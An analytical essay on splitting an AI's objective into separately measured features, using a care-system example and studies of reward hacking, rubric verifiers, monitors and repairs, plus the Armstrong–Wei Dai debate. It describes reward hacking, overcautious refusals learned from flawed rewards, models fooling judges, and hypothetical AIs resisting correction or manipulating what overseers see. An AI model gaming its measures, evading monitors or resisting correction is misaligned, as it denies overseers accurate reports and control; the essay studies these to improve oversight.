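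Weighting all the parts at once therefore tends to favour a feature with many parts, while weighting the headings first tends to penalise each of those parts. The nested soft minimum has the second problem, because it keeps the weight of company at a third however many parts the designer finds. That is right if splitting only describes company in more detail, but wrong if the family discovers while splitting that company includes more of what matters than they had realised. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports an experiment with 336 participants in which the weights also depended on which attribute people compared the others with.

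### When to stop dividing

Decision analysts must also choose how far to divide an objective. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for building a good objectives hierarchy (also called a value tree). But Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's work, which set out much of the theory in 1976, suggests some limits.

Splitting a feature can cause errors when the parts are added back together. A weighted sum is valid only if the attributes are preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-offs people would accept between some of them don't depend on the levels of the others. Time with others and being understood probably fail this test. The old man might give up a good deal of comfort for another hour with people who understand him, but none for another hour with people who don't. If the designer splits company into these two features and adds them up, a plan with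 many hours of visits from people who don't understand him will score too high. The designer could combine the two with another rule, such as taking the minimum, or keep company as a single feature.

Proxy attributes, such as hours in the house, are another limit. Marttunen and colleagues cite Keeney and Raiffa, who note that working out how a proxy relates to the real objective can be so hard that people fall back on rules of thumb. They also describe a 1987 experiment in which people compared ways of controlling pollution. Participants consistently gave too much weight to emissions, a proxy, relative to illness, the fundamental objective. If the old man's family splits company into visits, telephone calls and minutes of speech, they may overvalue three proxies instead of one.

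Size is a problem too. Pöyhönen advises that a value tree should include every relevant aspect but be as small as possible. The trees in the 61 decisions had between 3 and 51 objectives at the lowest level. In trees with more than twenty, over two-thirds of them had weights of 0.05 or less. In three decisions with 17 to 27 objectives, the five to eight least important together weighed as much as the most important one. An AI that used such weights in a sum could give up the most important objective for small gains in several minor ones.

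Given these limits, splitting a feature makes more sense when it replaces a proxy with something an observer can check more directly, and when people can still judge how the parts fit together. A failed measure alone is not a good reason to split a feature. If a family divides company into visits and telephone calls, the list gets longer, but the care system can still satisfy it by paying strangers to visit and telephone.

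## The reply that failures become local and visible

Dividing company into visits and telephone calls may not stop the care system from gaming the score, but it could help the old man's family find out how the system did it. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as part of the appeal of rubrics, which people can understand and control more easily than a single rating because they can read each criterion. Decomposition might therefore be worthwhile even if every feature measure can fail. This reply has three premises:

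1. People can trace a failure to particular features.
2. A person or a monitor can notice the failure there before it does too much harm.
3. Repairing those features leaves the others intact.

The reply can be true even if some proxy failure always remains. Suppose the care system finds one new trick every year, without ever running out, and the old man gets nothing of value until somebody stops it. If separate scores let his family find and stop each trick in a month, he loses a twelfth of what the system could have given him. If they need nine months with a single score, he loses three-quarters.

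### Tracing a failure to features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, traced reward hacking to features of a reward that nobody had written down. They collected a language model's answers to the same prompts before and after it was trained on human feedback. They then trained a new reward function to pick out the later model's answer from a set that included four of the earlier model's. A function that can do this has learned roughly what the training rewarded. In tests where the researchers knew the real reward, the reconstructed one ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89 for five reward models.

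Next, a sparse autoencoder divided the reconstructed reward into features. To find the ones responsible for hacking, Beigi and colleagues took answers that scored well without being good and calculated how much each feature added to their reward. They flagged a feature if its contribution was positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For example, they would flag a feature that usually adds 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, if it added more than 0.4 to the reward for these answers.

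In a case where training had favoured long answers, they flagged 22 features. Eight were for wordy elaboration, six for repetition, five for needless caveats and three for padded lists. In an overcautious case they flagged 19, for refusals, hedging and mentions of safety. The flagged features also detected hacking well. Their combined contribution was higher for a hacked answer than for an honest one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward and 58% to 79% for simple rules such as checking length.

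These results support the first premise for hacking people already recognise. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked answers, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated hacking. The feature descriptions are also uncertain. GPT-4o wrote each one from the hundred passages that most strongly activated the feature, and the researchers report no human check. All the passages came from hacked answers, so a feature that also has good uses could get a description that mentions only the bad ones.

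The experiment also poses a slight problem for defenders of decomposition, because the training used a single learned score and the researchers found the features afterwards. If people can break a single score into features after it fails, they may not need to build it from features to know what went wrong.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) chose their features in advance. They used 160,800 pairs of conversations in which a person had preferred one of the two, and had GPT-4-turbo label every conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features that the designers wanted the reward model to learn. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were "spoiler" features that it might learn by accident. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed the reward when the others stayed the same.

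Before the reward model learned from these pairs, harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points. Afterwards, harmlessness raised it by 2.09 points, and the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the intended direction, although eloquence still raised the reward.

Revel and colleagues also had another model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model agreed with people on 74% of pairs before the rewriting and 71% after. Tone was the only spoiler feature with a significant effect. When the preferred conversation became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13%. The effect is small, but it is better evidence than a correlation in the original data.

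When the reward model and the person disagreed, it was harder to tell which was wrong. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the person on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. The two models may make the same mistake, or people may have chosen carelessly between similar answers. Revel and colleagues think noisy human choices are partly responsible, in which case the designer should fix the data rather than change the features.

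The researchers also found that some labels were unstable when they compared labels from different models, and they had no systematic way to find spoiler features. If the reward model had scored answers higher for mentioning doctors, and this was not one of the 19 features, the analysis would have attributed the effect to whichever listed features usually accompany mentions of doctors.

Rubrics should make failures easier to trace, because the criteria exist before anything goes wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could list every criterion that the training verifier passed and all three reference models rejected. They identified the common kinds of error only afterwards, when GPT-5.4 described what had led the verifier to err in each case and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Experts had labelled about 3,200 judgements in each field, and the reference models' unanimous rejections matched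 the experts' failing grades fairly well, scoring about 80 out of 100. This comparison checked the reference models but not the sorting.

The proportions of the different errors hardly changed during training. They were also nearly the same in medicine and science and for both verifiers, even though the weaker verifier made about seven times as many errors. The problem therefore lay mostly in how verifiers read criteria in general. If a designer rewrote only the criteria the model had already gamed, the verifier would probably make the same mistakes with others.

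### Failures that belong to no feature

A failure can come from the rule that combines the features, even when each feature is sound. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a small language model trained to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of criteria as its reward. Training raised its score on rubrics of this kind from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

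The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the reward combined them. When the model earned credit for a group of criteria only by meeting all of them, this recovered about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference. Someone who inspected the criteria one at a time would have missed the main cause. In dialogue and creative writing, however, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model.

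The researchers could also detect the faulty incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping the advice and naming an item instead. The researchers chose edits that imitated what trained models do, so this test also depended on knowing roughly what to look for.

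The evidence on whether a single score would have done better is mixed. In the same medical experiment, asking the judge for one score for the whole checklist recovered nearly 40% of the loss, slightly more than grouping the criteria did. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes a checklist-based judge that trained better models than specialised reward models did, even though the reward models were more accurate on a standard test.

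People also can't trace a failure to a feature that isn't on the list. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things an answer should contain and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things it should avoid. These results look like a large improvement and a small decline, but judges working without the rubric lowered their ratings by 2.91 points out of 7 for conciseness and 0.85 for accuracy. Separate scores also don't help when one action games every measure, as coaching the old man's answers to a questionnaire did.

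### Noticing the failure in time

In the effort example, the aggregation rule affects how easy the failure is to notice. Under a plain sum, the family would see a score of 30 for company and 0 for both comfort and independence. They would immediately know that something was wrong, although a single total of 30 would have looked excellent. A hard minimum does the most to limit the damage, but it also hides the clearest sign of failure, the uneven scores, because all three are 4.29, which is higher than the 3.33 that honest work would have produced.

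If the scores look normal, somebody has to compare them with a better measure. *Rubric Dropout* repeats its comparison with a stronger judge every 20 training steps. *MetaRubric* tests the scores without a stronger judge, by deleting the part of an answer that should have earned credit for a criterion and grading the answer again. If the judge still gives credit, the credit didn't depend on that content. The family could similarly check whether the company score would fall if nobody spoke to the old man.

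Wahi describes a working system in which a second measure exposed the gaming. The system identified defects and explained its decisions, and a judge assessed the explanations. After an automatic change to the system's instructions, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, while its precision in identifying defects did not change. Anyone could read the new instructions, but Wahi warns that people may still struggle to predict the effect of a small change in wording.

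The better measure may be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that 18 judges had accuracies ranging from about 56% to 85% on the harder half of disputed rubric items, where guessing would have given 50%. The review also describes an experiment in which models trained against judges that reasoned before grading learned to write answers that fooled even the stronger judge used as the standard. A monitor with the same weaknesses as the feature measure would miss such failures.

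In a more encouraging experiment from the review, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent that couldn't see the judge flagged all six runs. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a monitor can sometimes recognise hacking without knowing which fault the model is exploiting.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that can be calculated without an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then compared how likely those answers were with and without it. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the reference models' scores at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak verifiers, the training score kept rising after the reference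 scores had peaked, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

A designer can use this measure to decide when to stop training, but it is a single number for the whole model and doesn't show which criterion is at fault. A failure can therefore be visible without being local. To repair the measure, the designer still has to compare judgements criterion by criterion.

### Repairing one feature

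All three premises can hold for a small fault. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a criterion that required a poem to avoid alliteration. The verifier flagged "his heart", so the criterion's writer specified that alliteration meant the poetic repetition of stressed initial consonants. The verifier's verdicts then matched the writer's, both on the original answer and on a version the writer had edited to reverse the correct verdict. The fault was in one criterion, the writer noticed it before training, and there was no reason to expect the repair to affect the other criteria.

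*RubricArmor* (2026) argues that defects in rubrics should be repaired more often. It notes that earlier studies diagnosed reward hacking or tried to limit it during training, but did not repair the rubrics.

Beigi and colleagues repaired several features at once. They flagged the features linked to hacking, then tried ignoring them, penalising them, capping their total contribution, and retraining the model on its own answers that scored well without them. The table compares the results with ordinary training on the flawed reward and with the best method that didn't use the flagged features. The first two columns come from a test in which the researchers knew the true reward.

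| Method | True reward | Excess of flawed reward over true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Best method without flagged features | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Ignore flagged features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Penalise flagged features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Limit flagged features | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Retrain on better answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

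Penalising the flagged features removed 78% of the excess. It also raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 89.8% to 91.2%, and Beigi and colleagues report that general abilities stayed within 3% of the original model's. This is good evidence that a repair can leave other features largely intact. However, the test of overcaution measured only refusals, so it would not have detected a new kind of hacking unrelated to refusals.

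Changes that don't target particular features can have larger side effects. After Revel and colleagues trained their reward model on the new preferences, it corrected its ranking of 26% of the pairs but misranked another 8% that it had previously ranked correctly.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A repair can also fail if it forbids one bad action without changing why that action scored well, because the system may then choose the closest action that the rule doesn't cover. This is called the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If the family forbids the care system from paying strangers to sit in the next room, it might pay a neighbour to do so. If they forbid all payments, it might invite a cousin who watches television in the kitchen and ignores the old man.

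Suppose the system has four ways to fake company, which add 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.1 points to the score per unit of effort. The family forbids them one at a time, starting with the one that adds the most points. The table shows the true total after each rule, calculated as in the earlier effort examples.

| Best way left to fake company | True total, plain sum | True total, square roots | True total, hard minimum |
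|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points per unit | 0 | 4 | 8.57 |
| 2 points per unit | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 points per unit | 0 | 5.71 | 7.5 |
| 1.1 points per unit | 0 | 6.45 | 6.88 |
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under a plain sum, the first three rules don't help, because the system moves all its effort to the next trick. A family that judged each rule by its results might give up just before adding the one that would have worked. Under a sum of square roots, every rule helps.

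Under a hard minimum, each of the first three rules makes the old man worse off. As company becomes harder to fake, the system spends more effort on faking it and less on comfort and independence. So the third premise is false here, even though the family didn't change how the system measures comfort and independence.

Forbidding tricks one at a time works if people can list them all. If the system could choose only among twenty weekly timetables, the family could check every one. An ordinary household has far too many possible arrangements to check, and a more capable system will think of more of them. Wahi describes a similar process, called co-adaptation, in which people repair an evaluator and the next round of optimisation responds to the repair.

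### Treating a patch as an example

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposes that an AI should treat a patch as evidence about what people want. If told to avoid something, the AI would then also have a reason to avoid similar things. He compares this to image recognition, where a network trained on photographs of dogs learns a broader concept of a dog and doesn't treat everything outside those exact photographs as a cat.

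Armstrong writes the AI's goal as W + Δ, where W is people's best attempt to say what they want and Δ represents their doubts about that attempt. He thinks people can give this kind of goal to an AI but not to an ordinary employee. A company that gives a manager a complicated goal also gives the manager more opportunities to misbehave, so it needs a target it can check. An AI's stated goal can be its actual motivation, in which case people need to define the goal well but don't need to measure it.

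His example is a robot on a grid that has to reach a flag and loses 1 point for every turn it takes. With no other penalty, it drives over a baby on the way. If the designers add a 100-point penalty for running over babies, the robot avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which people also value.

Armstrong then gives the robot six kinds of object whose value it doesn't know. It has learned from labelled examples that people value about one object in six, and value it a tenth as much as a baby. Crushing an unknown object therefore has an expected cost of 10/6, or about 1.67 points, so it is worth taking one extra turn to avoid an object but not two. The best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected reward of

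−9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.33.

The robot is now careful with objects that nobody has mentioned. It can also correct for people's overconfidence. Suppose people first estimate that they value one object in twelve, raise this to one in nine after the robot has crushed too many, and stop at one in six after repeated warnings that their estimates are too low. In hindsight, the correct figure is one in three. The robot can infer this figure from the pattern in their mistakes. Crushing an unknown object then loses an expected 3.33 points, so the robot takes a longer route that crushes only one object.

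The proposal makes repairs more effective by letting them spread, so they are no longer local. One lesson changes how the robot treats all six kinds of object, and a wrong lesson would spread just as widely. If the care system learned from the ban on paid strangers that paid visitors are not real company, it might also send away a nurse the old man likes.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked in the comments how the AI could discover that people had been too confident. Suppose a certain kind of computation is extremely bad, but people's stated goal gives it a value of zero with no uncertainty. The AI would then be certain that the value was zero, and no further evidence could change that. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was underdeveloped, and that his main point was that Goodhart's law can be defeated in certain circumstances.

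This objection applies to features people have left out. The robot can be careful about unknown objects because its model already includes the possibility that an object matters. If the care system can't represent independence, correcting its measures of comfort and company won't make it protect independence. Armstrong accepts that the AI would need a model rich enough to include preferences people have never stated, such as valuing certain objects only in pairs.

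Wei Dai also asked whether the AI's uncertainty would ever end. Armstrong said it would not end completely, because some concepts are fuzzy even to someone who knows everything about the universe and human brains. Wei Dai answered that an AI with a permanently fuzzy goal could waste astronomical resources on values that people might have had but don't. Armstrong would accept this known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially since he thinks people value additional resources less the more they have.

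Wei Dai's most serious objection was that the AI might interfere if people tried to clarify their own values. Their clarified values would differ from its goal, and they would want to change the AI or turn it off. People would therefore need the AI to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, and their safety would depend mostly on that. Armstrong had already said that he wasn't trying to design a corrigible AI, only one that doesn't behave too badly. He replied that he was researching several approaches without knowing which would work, and that the loss from a fuzzy goal could be worth accepting. Neither point explains why the AI would let people correct it, so the objection stands. The third premise assumes that people can repair a feature, but separating the features doesn't ensure that the system will let them.

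Charlie Steiner raised a related problem with how the AI learns from corrections. The AI has to interpret corrections through a model of the people who gave them, and it might follow that model to an absurd extreme. Giving it more models to choose from isn't enough, because the one that predicts people best might describe them as physical systems without intentions. People would then have to exclude bad models of themselves, much as they had to exclude bad actions.

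### Whether alignment can be divided

In August 2026, alongside his three-part research programme, Armstrong argued more broadly that nobody can divide alignment into simpler problems without also solving some of the problem of generalisation, which means extending values sensibly to new situations. This claim counts against local repair. Each method of control depends on assumptions that hold in the situations its designers imagined, but a strong optimiser searches for higher scores in unusual situations, where those assumptions are most likely to fail.

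His main example is a plan to rely on uncoerced feedback from a reliably informed human. Designers can't satisfy this requirement separately from everything else people value, although it looks narrow. A complete list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but useless, so the AI has to summarise and decide which details matter. Whether it should mention that its plan might hurt insects, for example, depends partly on whether insects can suffer and how much their suffering counts.

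"Uncoerced" is no easier to isolate. Threatening someone with a gun is clearly coercion, but people also make decisions under social, financial and emotional pressure. If a child is about to die and there is no time to explain, people would want the AI to use that pressure to make a parent act. They would not want it to create the emergency or let a preventable one develop. They also would not want it to take over the world to make their feedback as well informed and free as possible. Armstrong argues that the phrase means something to us, but that we can't define it for every situation without bringing in our other values.

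He has worked on several methods that separate out one part of the problem, and he says they succeed only within narrow limits. For example, designers can make an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. The AI then has no reason to stop them, but it also has no reason to preserve the switch, and it might melt the switch down for its metal.

The argument is strongest against the second premise, because noticing a failure requires the kind of feedback in Armstrong's example. If the care system summarises the old man's week for his family, it controls what they learn about his visitors. The argument also affects the third premise. Suppose the family repairs the company score by counting only visits that the man says he enjoyed. The system could then make him so dependent on the visitors that he is afraid to complain. The repair to the company score would have failed because it ignored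 independence.

But Armstrong's claim is about dividing alignment without generalisation, and people who repair features are usually generalising. When the family rejects both the paid neighbour and the cousin in the kitchen, they extend their idea of company to arrangements they hadn't considered. Armstrong allows that a method could succeed with limited generalisation by the AI if it used people's ability to generalise in this way. His argument also rests on examples and plausible assumptions rather than a proof. It gives little reason to doubt repairs like the one to the alliteration criterion, where the author understood every case that arose.

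How far people can rely on local repair therefore depends partly on where they get their information. If the old man's daughter and nurse visit him, they can notice that he has had a lonely week without the system's summary, at least until the system learns to influence what they see.
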